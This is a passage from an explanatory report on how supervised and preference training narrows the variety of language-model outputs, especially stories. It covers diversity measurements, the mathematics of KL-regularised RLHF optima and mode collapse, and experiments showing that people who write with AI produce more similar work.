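One of the 15 tasks used prompts from WritingPrompts, a collection of story ideas. The base model's stories varied more than its responses to any other task, apart from a few measures on which they were not the highest, and they lost a great deal in training:

| Checkpoint | Embedding distance | Vendi score (maximum 16) | Wins against the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
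| Base | 0.540 | 6.9 | – |
| Think after SFT | 0.240 | 2.9 | 96.8% |
| Think after DPO | 0.205 | 2.6 | 98.0% |
| Think, final | 0.199 | 2.6 | 97.3% |
| Instruct after SFT | 0.276 | 3.2 | 93.1% |
| Instruct after DPO | 0.225 | 2.8 | 96.9% |
| Instruct, final | 0.202 | 2.6 | 97.3% |
| RL-Zero (six models) | 0.523–0.546 | 6.7–7.0 | about 50% |

For stories, the contrast between the two lines nearly disappears. SFT removed 56 percent of the base model's variety in Think and 49 percent in Instruct, while DPO removed 6 and 9 percent. The DPO figures are small partly because they are shares of the base model's variety. Relative to what remained after SFT, DPO further reduced the distance between stories by 15 percent in Think and 18 percent in Instruct.

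The last column shows how GPT-4.1 mini judged each model's stories against the base model's. Most of the improvement it found also came with SFT. The base model is easy to beat because it wasn't trained to answer requests, and GPT-4.1 mini may favour the polished style of other language models. Karouzos and colleagues treat these judgments as supplementary evidence. The judgments support the claim that trained models write more acceptable stories, but they don't measure whether readers would give up variety for that improvement.

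The stories grew more alike in content while their wording became more varied. Word variety in the Think line rose from 0.23 to 0.80, on a scale with a maximum of 1. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula et al., 2025) reported nearly the opposite, that preference tuning reduces variety of form and preserves variety of meaning. The story study measured form by counting words, while Shypula and colleagues looked at syntax and also took response quality into account. The disagreement is a reason not to describe the loss as simply one of style or of ideas.

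Karouzos and colleagues tested two other possible explanations. A model that plans its story in writing might keep arriving at the same plan, so they made the Think models answer without reasoning. The distance between stories rose from 0.199 to 0.245, still less than half of the base model's 0.540. They had also sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, lower than the developers recommend for the base model. At the recommended setting, the base model's Vendi score was 7.9 instead of 6.9, so the lower temperature had, if anything, made the gap look smaller.

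The RL-Zero result doesn't show that reinforcement learning is safe for fiction, because none of those models received a reward for creative writing. The judge rated their stories about as good as the base model's, so the training seems not to have affected their storytelling. It had more effect on their responses to Alpaca, a set of general instructions. There the RL-Zero model with general rewards beat the base model in 77 percent of comparisons and kept only about half of the base model's embedding distance, although its Vendi score barely changed.

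### How much of the loss is quality control?

Some of a base model's variety consists of mistakes. Sixteen attempts at a maths problem may differ because ten of them are each wrong in a different way, and few users would miss those ten. Karouzos and colleagues cite Thom Lake and colleagues (2025) for the objection that diversity falls largely because of this kind of quality control.

One test of whether training reduces variety only by removing errors used six tasks with checkable answers. It compared the embedding distance among all 16 responses with the distance among the correct ones alone. If training only removed errors, the distance among correct responses would stay the same. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the distance among all responses fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.078 in the final Instruct model, a drop of 0.094. Among correct responses it fell from 0.135 to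 0.074, a drop of 0.061, so about 65 percent of the loss remained when errors were excluded.

The share depends heavily on the task. For the final Instruct model, the same subtraction gives 91 percent for instructions with checkable constraints, such as a required word count, 60 to 70 percent for the three sets of maths problems, and 62 percent and 10 percent for the two sets of programming tasks. The paper's text gives somewhat different shares, and its detailed figures don't support the 38 percent it gives for the first programming set. By either set of figures, the objection is mostly wrong for following instructions but nearly right for the second set of programming tasks.

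The split is also less exact than it looks. The second calculation includes a problem only if the model solved it at least twice, and the base model solved fewer problems. Its correct answers therefore come from an easier set of problems, where answers may have less room to differ.

Nobody can make the same split for stories, because no answer key shows which of the base model's stories were errors. Some clearly fail, such as those that turn into a list of other story prompts. But if a base model answered a request for a ghost story with a letter of complaint from the ghost's landlord, one reader would call it a failure to follow the request and another would call it the best of the sixteen. A researcher could ask a judge to discard the bad stories first, but the result would then depend on that judge's taste. The fall in the Vendi score from 6.9 to 2.6 therefore reflects both the removal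 of failures and the loss of worthwhile stories, in unknown proportions.

### Elias in the lighthouse

Another way to locate the loss is to look in the training data for the source of a recognisable habit. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models, using only bare requests such as "Write a story". The models were GPT-5.4-Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and a version of Olmo that writes out its reasoning. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2 percent of the stories, the word "keeper" in 48.1 percent and a character called Elias in 26.5 percent. More than half of Claude's stories had the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

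From these stories the researchers picked out a core of 11 words. Besides Elias, keeper and lighthouse, it contains the names Mara and Elara and the occupations clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor. At least one of the 11 appeared in 88.3 percent of the stories. Since Hamilton and Mimno chose the words for being common in the models' stories, a high figure is unsurprising in itself. The comparison with other writing is more telling. These are the rates per million words:

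| Word | Models' stories | Novels, 2007–2021 | Fiction in Olmo 3's pre-training data | Fiction in Olmo 3's post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The name Elias is about 900 times as common in the models' stories as in published novels, so this habit didn't come from reproducing the proportions of human fiction. The post-training data comes closest to the models' stories, but of the 78,958 stories that Hamilton and Mimno found in it, only about 3,000, or 3.8 percent, contained any of the 11 words.

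The words become more frequent at the later stages, appearing in 3.0 percent of the stories in the SFT data, 8.0 percent in the DPO data and 10.9 percent in the reinforcement learning data. Hamilton and Mimno take this as a sign that small datasets can have a disproportionate effect when developers combine them with powerful preference methods.

The rates fit that explanation but don't establish it. SFT had the lowest rate, but it supplied so many more stories that about 70 percent of those with a core word came from it. For the preference pairs, the researchers counted words only in the chosen story. If the rejected stories contained just as many lighthouses, the pairs wouldn't train a model to favor lighthouses. The words may also be in the data because earlier models already overused them. The name Elara is almost absent from novels but fairly common in post-training fiction, which suggests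 that earlier models wrote some of those stories.

To test whether the 3,000 stories cause the pattern, researchers could remove them, retrain the model and count the lighthouses in its new stories. With less compute, they could generate a thousand stories from each of Olmo 3's public checkpoints and see at which stage the name Elias appears. Hamilton and Mimno did neither. The other three models' training data is not public, so the claim that they learned the habit from similar preference data is a reasonable guess. Hamilton and Mimno also offer a guess about why these stories win out, but leave the question to later work. Much of the post-training fiction is fan fiction or has adult content, and developers may train models to avoid both, which would leave gentle, generic stories as the safe choice.

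### A habit that began with a reward

A company can inspect its own training rewards, which outside researchers can't. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models came to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures so often in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175 percent more common in ChatGPT's responses. The habit was strongest when users had chosen the playful "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of those that mentioned goblins.

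OpenAI then compared responses that the model gave to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with creature words and some without. In 76.2 percent of the datasets the company checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score responses with goblins or gremlins higher. The reward applied only to responses given under the Nerdy instructions, but during training the words also became more frequent in responses without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion.

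OpenAI describes a loop that could spread such a habit. A reward favours a playful style, and some of the playful responses mention goblins. The model then mentions goblins more often, developers reuse its responses as examples for SFT, and the next model learns the habit by imitation. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The company withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. However, GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4 had.

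This is stronger evidence than a word count because it identifies a reward that favoured the habit and traces the habit through training. It is still one company's account of one verbal tic, and a reward for a personality differs from readers' judgments of stories. But it does make the loss of variety harder to attribute to a single stage. If a reward creates a habit in one model and SFT passes it to the next, testing only the second model would place the loss at SFT. The same could be true of Olmo 3, which learned from other companies' models.

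### Can users still get something different?

A narrow default matters less if a user can get something else by asking. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes "default collapse", in which a model's responses concentrate on one perspective when the request doesn't specify one, from "steerability", the model's ability to take up a different perspective on instruction. A model could always write about lighthouses by default and still write an excellent story about a tax office when asked.

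To see whether training damages both, Dierking and colleagues trained models on everyday choices that reflect cultural values, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. Each question had two reasonable answers, and the training always favoured the same side. They then tested the models on new questions, with and without an instruction to take a particular side. A question counted as steerable only if the model could take either side when instructed.

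Before training, Meta's Llama-3.1 was steerable on 88 percent of the questions. After three rounds of SFT on the same data, it chose the trained side by default on essentially every question, and steerability had fallen to 0.9 percent. Preference training also reduced steerability, by an amount that depended on the KL penalty. In DPO runs on GPT-4.1 mini, steerability stayed above 80 percent with a strong penalty (β = 2) and fell below 25 percent with a weak one (β = 0.05).

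Disagreement in the training data did little to preserve variety. Dierking and colleagues repeated the RLHF runs with a quarter of the preference labels reversed, as if one rater in four had favoured the other side. With the weakest KL penalty, the model chose the majority's side on 93 percent of new questions, compared with 92 percent when the labels were unanimous. Only a near-even split of 55 to 45 made a clear difference, and the model still chose the majority's side on 70 percent of questions.

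The loss was much milder when models answered in their own words. A judge model rated how well Llama-3.1 followed an instruction to argue for the side that training had disfavoured, where 7 meant it followed the instruction fully and 4 meant it gave a neutral answer. The average rating fell from 6.28 to 5.12. Some versions could still argue for the right option even though they could no longer select it.

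The narrowed Llama-3.1 also recovered the ability after further training in which it only had to recognise which answer matched a described perspective. Steerability returned to 95 percent, though the model still chose the trained side by default on 90 percent of questions. The recognition questions resembled the steering instructions, which may explain part of the recovery. Even so, the narrowed model had evidently kept much of what it needed to answer differently.

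These experiments used a deliberately one-sided signal and questions about values, so the percentages don't carry over to fiction. A test of steerability for stories would also need to compare multiple responses to the same request. A model might move its story from a lighthouse to a tax office when asked, but still write about a lonely inspector named Elias in each of fifty responses.

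## Why does training on preferences narrow what a model writes?

Karouzos and colleagues traced most of Olmo 3's lost variety to SFT. That loss is easy to explain, because a model that perfectly imitated narrow examples would be just as narrow. The further loss during preference training is harder to explain, because readers may be almost evenly divided between two kinds of story, yet a model trained on their choices can end up writing only one. The exact formula for the best possible solution to the RLHF objective explains part of this loss.

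### The exact solution

Written out in full for a single request, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The reward *r*(*y*) equals β times the logarithm of $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, so the two sums combine into one:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The values in the denominator don't add up to 1, so they are not yet a probability distribution. Dividing them by their total, *Z*, makes them one:

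$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

*Z* does not depend on the model being trained. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when two distributions are identical. The objective is therefore highest when the model equals π*, which gives each response its original probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled.

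Nobody can compute *Z* for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible text. But it cancels out when we compare two responses:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} \times \exp\Big(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\beta}\Big)$$

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this ratio to explain the loss of variety. They argue that a model may collapse because training has worked, since the target distribution is already narrow.

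### Two endings, 55 to 45

Suppose a story can end with a reunion or a parting. The reference model writes each ending half the time, and 55 percent of readers prefer the reunion. In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in scores that corresponds to 55 percent is ln(55/45), or about 0.20. Because the endings start out equally likely, the odds of a reunion in the optimum are (55/45) raised to the power 1/β:

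| β | Reunion | Parting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 2% |

The readers' preferences are the same in every row. A small β magnifies the difference in scores before the exponential is applied, so when a slight majority of readers prefers one version, the model writes that version almost every time. DPO has the same optimum, so it would give the same percentages if training reached it.

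Readers gain little from this narrowing. If each reader receives one story at random, a model that writes the reunion 55 percent of the time gives 50.5 percent of readers the ending they prefer. A model that writes it 98 percent of the time raises that figure only to about 55 percent, and hardly anyone gets a story that ends in a parting.

Most requests have far more than two possible answers. If a model starts with a million equally likely stories whose rewards follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, readers would split about 56 to 44 over a typical pair. At the training optimum, the effective number of stories is about 980,000 for β = 1, about 135,000 for β = 0.1, and a few hundred for β = 0.05.

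These values of β are for rewards on the Bradley-Terry scale. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so the same β can be a strong penalty in one experiment and a weak one in another.

### When would a model match its readers?

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for training that virtually disregards a minority's preferences. Their simplest example has no KL penalty. If 51 percent of raters prefer one response, it earns a slightly higher reward, so the best strategy is to give it every time. With a KL penalty of weight β, the model would split its responses about 60 to 40 at β = 0.1 and 98 to 2 at β = 0.01.

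The split remains at β = 1 because the Bradley-Terry model and the optimum then use the same exponential. The odds that a reader prefers A to B are $e^{r_A - r_B}$. The odds that the model writes A instead of B are $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$ multiplied by the reference model's odds. The two are equal for every pair only if β is 1 and the reference model gives all responses the same probability.

Real reference models don't do that, and no single β can correct for it. If the reference model wrote the reunion only 40 percent of the time, a β of about 0.33 would bring it to 55 percent. If it already wrote the reunion 60 percent of the time, no β would bring it down to 55 percent, because the reunion's higher reward can only raise its share. The right β therefore differs from pair to pair, but a developer normally sets one for the whole training run.

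A uniform reference model isn't a practical alternative, because it would give gibberish the same probability as prose. Xiao and colleagues tried an objective that matches the split in raters' preferences without using the reference model. On a small model, OPT-1.3B, perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable the text is) was more than 2,300, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF. In standard RLHF, the reference model keeps the text readable but also prevents the trained model from matching the raters' split exactly.

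Xiao and colleagues want the model to match the split in people's preferences only for requests whose answer depends on opinion or taste. They also note that β = 1 is right only if the reward model is accurate. Reward models often overfit their training data, and adjusting β can help correct the scale of their scores. If a reward model scored a 55 to 45 split as a difference of 0.4 instead of 0.2, a β of 2 would restore the original split.

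### Habits inherited from the reference model

Preference training can also leave an imbalance in place when readers have no preference. If two endings have the same reward, the exponential factor is the same for both, so their ratio stays as it was in the reference model. A model that starts with 90 percent reunions still writes 90 percent reunions at the optimum, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this is usual when training on checkable answers, where every correct answer scores 1. For fiction, preference training would therefore not correct a narrow range left by SFT unless the rarer stories scored higher.

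When the rarer response does score higher, β determines which one dominates, and both appear often only within a limited range of β. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, the common response has a reward of 0.75 and the rarer one has a reward of 1, but the reference model makes the common response about 6.7 times as likely. The two become equally likely at a β of about 0.13. The rarer response gets 16 percent of their combined probability at β = 1, 65 percent at β = 0.1 and 96 percent at β = 0.05.

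If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, a β of 0.001 makes the higher-reward response more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. GX-Chen and colleagues describe that β as commonly used. They find the same problem when developers replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the model directly for spreading out its probabilities.

The proof in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) that KL and entropy terms prevent mode collapse only seems to contradict this. It uses the same formula to show that if the reference model gives every response some probability, the optimum does too, so the optimum can never consist of a single response. But a story's probability can be above zero and still be so low, such as one in 10⁴³, that a reader would never see it.

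### Does the direction of the KL penalty matter?

The standard penalty is the "reverse" KL divergence, which averages over the new model's responses. The "forward" version averages over the reference model's responses:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

Forward KL becomes very large if the new model almost never gives a response that the reference model gives often. It therefore has a reputation for preserving the whole range of a distribution, while reverse KL has a reputation for concentrating on one part of it. Some researchers have proposed using forward KL to keep more variety.

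GX-Chen and colleagues show that its reputation doesn't carry over automatically to reward maximisation. With a forward penalty, the optimum is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where Λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two responses with equal rewards have the same denominator, so their original imbalance persists here too. A higher reward makes the denominator smaller, and a weak penalty again concentrates the probability on the best response.

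For the story with two endings, the forward penalty preserves somewhat more variety than the reverse penalty at the same β. It gives the reunion 81 percent at β = 0.1 and 89 percent at β = 0.05, compared with 88 and 98 percent under the reverse penalty. But the reunion's share under the forward penalty still rises as β falls, to about 98 percent at β = 0.01.

Researchers still disagree about how much the choice of divergence matters. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) presents it as a neglected way to reduce how much diversity models lose when trained on checkable answers. The results above are compatible with some practical benefit, but they don't support choosing forward KL on its reputation alone.

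### Why frequent answers gain faster

The closed-form optimum describes where training should end up. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) examine how a model gets there and argue that maximising expected return, here the average reward, is enough to cause collapse.

Their simplified learner chooses among a fixed set of outcomes, with probabilities $p_i$, and takes continuous small steps that increase the average reward. An outcome's advantage, $a_i$, is its reward minus the current average. The ratio between two outcomes then changes at the rate

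$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Training makes an outcome more likely according to how good it is and how often the model already produces it. If a model writes reunions 50 percent of the time, partings 30 percent and failed stories 20 percent, and both endings score 1 while failures score 0, the average score is 0.8. Each ending therefore has an advantage of 0.2. Multiplying that advantage by how often the model writes each ending gives 0.10 for reunions and 0.06 for partings. Reunions gain more even though the two endings are equally good, and their growing lead makes them gain faster still. Sinha and colleagues call this a "rich-get-richer" loop.

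A more frequent ending can even increase faster than a better one for a time. If reunions scored 0.9 and partings scored 1, the average would be 0.75. The terms would then be equal, at 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 for the reunion and 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 for the parting. If reunions were any more common at the start, they would increase faster at first despite their lower score.

The loop needs some outcomes with lower rewards, such as the failed stories, so Sinha and colleagues' claim that collapse doesn't depend on unequal rewards needs qualifying. By their own equation, if every possible outcome had the same reward, all the advantages would be zero and nothing would change. As the worse outcomes become rare, the advantages shrink and the loop slows down.

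The argument also applies only to the reward term. With a KL penalty of any positive weight β, the full objective has a single best solution, the closed-form optimum, which keeps the original ratio of reunions to partings when rewards are equal. The rich-get-richer loop therefore explains how training might overshoot that optimum or behave without a penalty. Sinha and colleagues say that a KL penalty "merely opposes" the pressure to collapse and needs careful tuning, which is a fair description of a weak penalty.

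An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that this can happen. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to pick 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. At the optimum, the model would have kept its original ratio of 1s to 2s. Instead, across a range of values of β, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended with the model giving only one number, usually 1, which it had favoured from the start.

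The closed-form optimum doesn't explain this result, but Sinha and colleagues' loop predicts that the more frequent answer becomes even more frequent. Chance may also contribute, because a model learns from a limited number of sampled answers, and once it stops producing one of the numbers, it no longer gets rewards for that number.

### Do raters prefer familiar text?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that preference data is also biased toward familiar text, independently of its quality. They call this typicality bias. They cite psychological findings that people tend to like things they have met before and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Raters may therefore choose the more familiar of two equally good responses.

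Zhang and colleagues use the reference model's log-probability as a measure of how typical a text is, and they give it a weight α in the reward:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

They leave room for a noise term that is the same for every response to a request and so cancels out. Putting this reward into the closed-form optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

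The reference distribution now has an exponent greater than 1, which shifts probability from unlikely responses to likely ones. For example, a reference model might write 60 percent reunions and 40 percent partings, all of equal quality. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6, so the odds of a reunion become (60/40)⁶, or about 11.4 to 1. The model would then write roughly 92 percent reunions and 8 percent partings. Without the bias, the split would have stayed at 60 to 40.

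To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which each response has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They then measured how probable each response was under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, and tested whether these probabilities predicted which response had the higher helpfulness rating.

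More typical responses were more likely to win, with an estimated α of 0.57 for Llama and 0.65 for GLM, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Moving a response from one standard deviation less typical than its rival to one standard deviation more typical raised its predicted chance of winning by 17 to 19 percentage points. Using all 28,283 pairs and controlling for correctness gave slightly lower estimates, 0.46 and 0.49.

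The researchers also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets and tested them with five smaller base models. The models assigned the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. These tests did not control for quality, and GPT-4 supplied the judgments in one dataset, UltraFeedback, so its results are not evidence about human raters.

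The estimates support the claim that raters prefer typical text, but they don't show that familiarity causes the preference. Two responses can be equally correct while one is clearer or better organised, and the clearer one may also be more probable under a base model. HelpSteer's helpfulness ratings don't measure how readers judge fiction, where they may rate a story lower for a predictable ending.

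A larger problem is that Zhang and colleagues estimated α using the average log-probability per token, while the exponent in the formula applies to the probability of the whole response. In a story of 500 tokens, the total log-probability is 500 times the average, so a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of only about 0.001 on the total. At β = 0.1, the exponent would be about 1.01 instead of 6.7, and it would reach 2 only if β were about 0.001. The 92 to 8 split shows how the mechanism works, but the HelpSteer estimates don't support an effect of that size for whole stories.

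The bias could still matter. Suppose two stories have the same length and quality, but one has an average log-probability per token that is 0.2 higher. With a weight of 0.57 on that average, the more predictable story would gain about 0.11 in reward. At β = 0.1, this would roughly triple its probability relative to the other story, on top of any advantage it already had in the reference model.

### From the optimum to a trained model

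The closed-form results are proofs about an ideal case. Xiao and colleagues state two main assumptions, that the model can represent any distribution over responses and that training finds the best possible one. Real models use the same parameters for every request, so a change that improves one kind of story also affects others. Developers usually stop training before it reaches the optimum. Xiao and colleagues accept that stopping early can reduce the bias, but note that the optimum itself is still biased.

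According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook, reinforcement learning matches this target distribution only when the objective includes the KL penalty. Some training on checkable answers omits the penalty, but the model still tends toward solutions close to where it started because it learns from its own samples.

Another gap is that the formula gives probabilities for individual texts, while readers notice ideas. The share of stories that end in a reunion is the sum of the probabilities of all such stories. When Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, the reference model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suggest that differences in length may be responsible, since every extra token lowers a text's probability. Such lopsided probabilities make it impossible to match raters' preferences text by text.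 But they don't show that the model produces one kind of ending more often, because thousands of improbable stories can together make an ending common.

Actual training on open-ended requests has produced much smaller losses than the extreme cases in the theory. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small chat model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 10,000 English conversations from WildChat, using a reward model's scores. They tested two standard algorithms and compared ten responses to each of a separate set of requests:

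| | Before training | After GRPO | After RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in training | 10.94 | 14.80 | 15.56 |
| Embedding distance | 0.220 | 0.193 | 0.192 |
| Distinct responses out of ten | 4.01 | 3.96 | 3.88 |
| Word variety | 0.413 | 0.497 | 0.514 |

The reward rose considerably, while embedding distance fell by about 12 percent. The drop in the number of distinct responses was well within the margin of error, and word variety increased. The responses lost some variety in meaning, but the model was far from giving only one answer. Since the experiment began with a chat model, earlier training may already have removed much of the variety.

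The experiments by Dierking and colleagues are closer to the example of the two endings, though they used questions about values. Training amplified the majority there too, as the theory predicts, but 30 percent of the answers still took the minority's side when the labels were split 55 to 45.

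## In experiments, do people who write with AI produce more similar work?

Most experiments find that people who write with AI produce more similar texts than people who write alone, but the difference is usually small. This happens even though people can reject or rewrite the model's suggestions. Very few of these experiments can show whether preference training is responsible, because nearly all of them give people only a fully trained assistant.

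### Writing with a base model and with a tuned one

The most direct test of preference training's role is an experiment by Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* They hired 38 experienced writers and copyeditors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and collected 300 short essays on ten topics, such as what students most need to learn at school. In each session, a writer produced three essays on different topics: one without AI, one with the base model GPT-3, and one with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. Writers could request five possible continuations of their text at a time. They had to do this at least five times per essay but could reject every suggestion.

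Padmakumar and He compared each essay with the other nine on the same topic from the same group. They had a language model reduce every essay to a list of key points, then measured the overlap with Rouge-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. They also counted how many key points and five-word phrases were distinct.

| Measure | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
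|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of key points | 0.1536 | 0.1578 | 0.1660 |
| Distinct key points | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| Distinct five-word phrases | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

Essays written with InstructGPT were about 8 percent more similar to each other than essays written without AI. Essays written with GPT-3 were about 3 percent more similar, which could be chance. The InstructGPT group's difference from both other groups was statistically significant. The researchers also used a program to group similar key points, and the InstructGPT essays had the lowest share of distinct points at every grouping setting they tried.

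Writers relied on the two models to a similar degree. They accepted suggestions from both about 70 percent of the time, and GPT-3 contributed slightly more of the final text (36 percent of the characters, compared with 32 percent for InstructGPT). But InstructGPT's suggestions were more alike. The five continuations it offered at one time had an average similarity of 0.20, compared with 0.11 for GPT-3.

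The software recorded every keystroke, so Padmakumar and He could also separate the writers' own words from the model's. The key points people wrote themselves were about equally similar with either model, but the key points InstructGPT contributed were more similar to each other than those GPT-3 contributed. The phrases people typed themselves were no more repetitive than when they wrote without a model. Most of the added similarity therefore came from model text that people accepted, and there was little sign that the model changed how they wrote the rest.

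The significance tests probably overstate the strength of the evidence. They treat the essays' similarity scores as independent, but each essay also counts toward the scores of nine others, and each writer contributed about eight essays.

The comparison also can't separate the effect of preference training from that of SFT, since InstructGPT had gone through both. Karouzos and colleagues found that SFT removed most of the variety in Olmo 3's output. OpenAI also released these two models more than two years apart, so they may differ in ways unrelated to feedback. A cleaner experiment would have people write with versions of the same open model from before SFT, after SFT and after preference training. Later experiments have instead used finished assistants, so they measure the effect of AI help in general.

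### Better stories that are more alike

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, also asked whether readers liked the writing. They recruited 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group wrote without AI, another could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. About 88 percent of those who could ask for ideas did so. Another 600 people then rated six stories each, without knowing that some writers had access to AI.

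Access to one idea raised the average novelty rating by 5.4 percent, and access to five raised it by 8.1 percent. Ratings of "usefulness", which covered whether a story suited its audience and could become a publishable book, rose by 3.7 and 9.0 percent. Readers also found the stories more enjoyable, but not funnier.

Most of the gain went to less creative writers, those who had scored lower on the Divergent Association Task that everyone took beforehand. Access to five ideas raised the novelty of their stories by 10.7 percent and readers' ratings of how well written the stories were by up to 26.6 percent. The most creative writers already got high ratings without the ideas, and access made little difference to them.

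However, the stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser measured the embedding similarity between each story and the average of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one idea raised this similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. The scores of stories written without AI spanned 8.1 points, so the increases are 10.7 and 8.9 percent of that range. The range is an unreliable basis for comparison because it depends on the two most extreme stories.

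Even stories by people without AI averaged about 83 in similarity to a randomly chosen AI idea on their topic. Stories by people with access to AI were about four points closer to the AI's idea, which suggests that writers stayed near the starting point it gave them.

Readers rated the stories one at a time, and a story can be good even if many others resemble it. Suppose a hundred people enter a story contest. Each of them can improve their story with an idea from the model, whatever the others do. But the editor, who hoped to print twenty different stories, finds that fifteen have the same twist. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which the choice that is best for each person leaves the group worse off.

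The individual gain might shrink if everyone used the same model. Each reader in the experiment saw only six stories, which gave them little chance to tire of the plots GPT-4 produces most often. Someone who had read a hundred such stories might give the next one a lower score for novelty.

Doshi, Hauser and colleagues have since found in other settings that AI also improves individual work while making the work more similar overall. They describe studies that include caption contests and collaborative storytelling in *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

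### How large is the effect on average?

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) is a meta-analysis that statistically combines 61 results from 19 studies comparing people working with generative AI to people working without it. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect on similarity of *d* = 0.334.

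The number *d* expresses a difference between two groups in standard deviations:

$$d = \frac{\text{average similarity with AI} - \text{average similarity without AI}}{\text{standard deviation within the groups}}$$

If similarity follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a *d* of 0.334 means about 63 percent of works made with AI resemble the rest of their group more than the average work made without AI resembles the rest of its group. With no effect, the figure would be 50 percent. De Rooij and Biskjaer call the effect small but argue that it matters because so many people use similar systems.

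The effect was strongest when people had to generate ideas for a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker in open-ended exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, suggests that people rely more on a model's predictable suggestions when they need a specific solution. There was no strong evidence that the effect differed among the other types of task, which included writing and visual art.

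The size of the effect varies widely between studies. *Generative AI and Creativity*, an earlier meta-analysis by Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), found that AI help reduced variety by 0.86 standard deviations, more than twice the later estimate. It used only six results from four studies. The researchers estimated that about 94 percent of the variation among those results came from real differences between the experiments rather than chance. Without the most extreme result, the average reduction fell to 0.66 standard deviations.

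Some of the gap between 0.33 and 0.86 may come from how researchers calculate similarity. A score that averages one story's similarity to many others varies less than a score for a single pair of stories. Because *d* divides the change in similarity by the standard deviation, the same change gives a larger *d* when scores vary less.

Holzner and colleagues also found less benefit for individual writers than Doshi and Hauser's results might suggest. AI help improved people's creative performance by 0.27 standard deviations across all tasks, but by only 0.05 in creative writing, with a confidence interval from -0.41 to 0.51.

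### When AI ideas add variety

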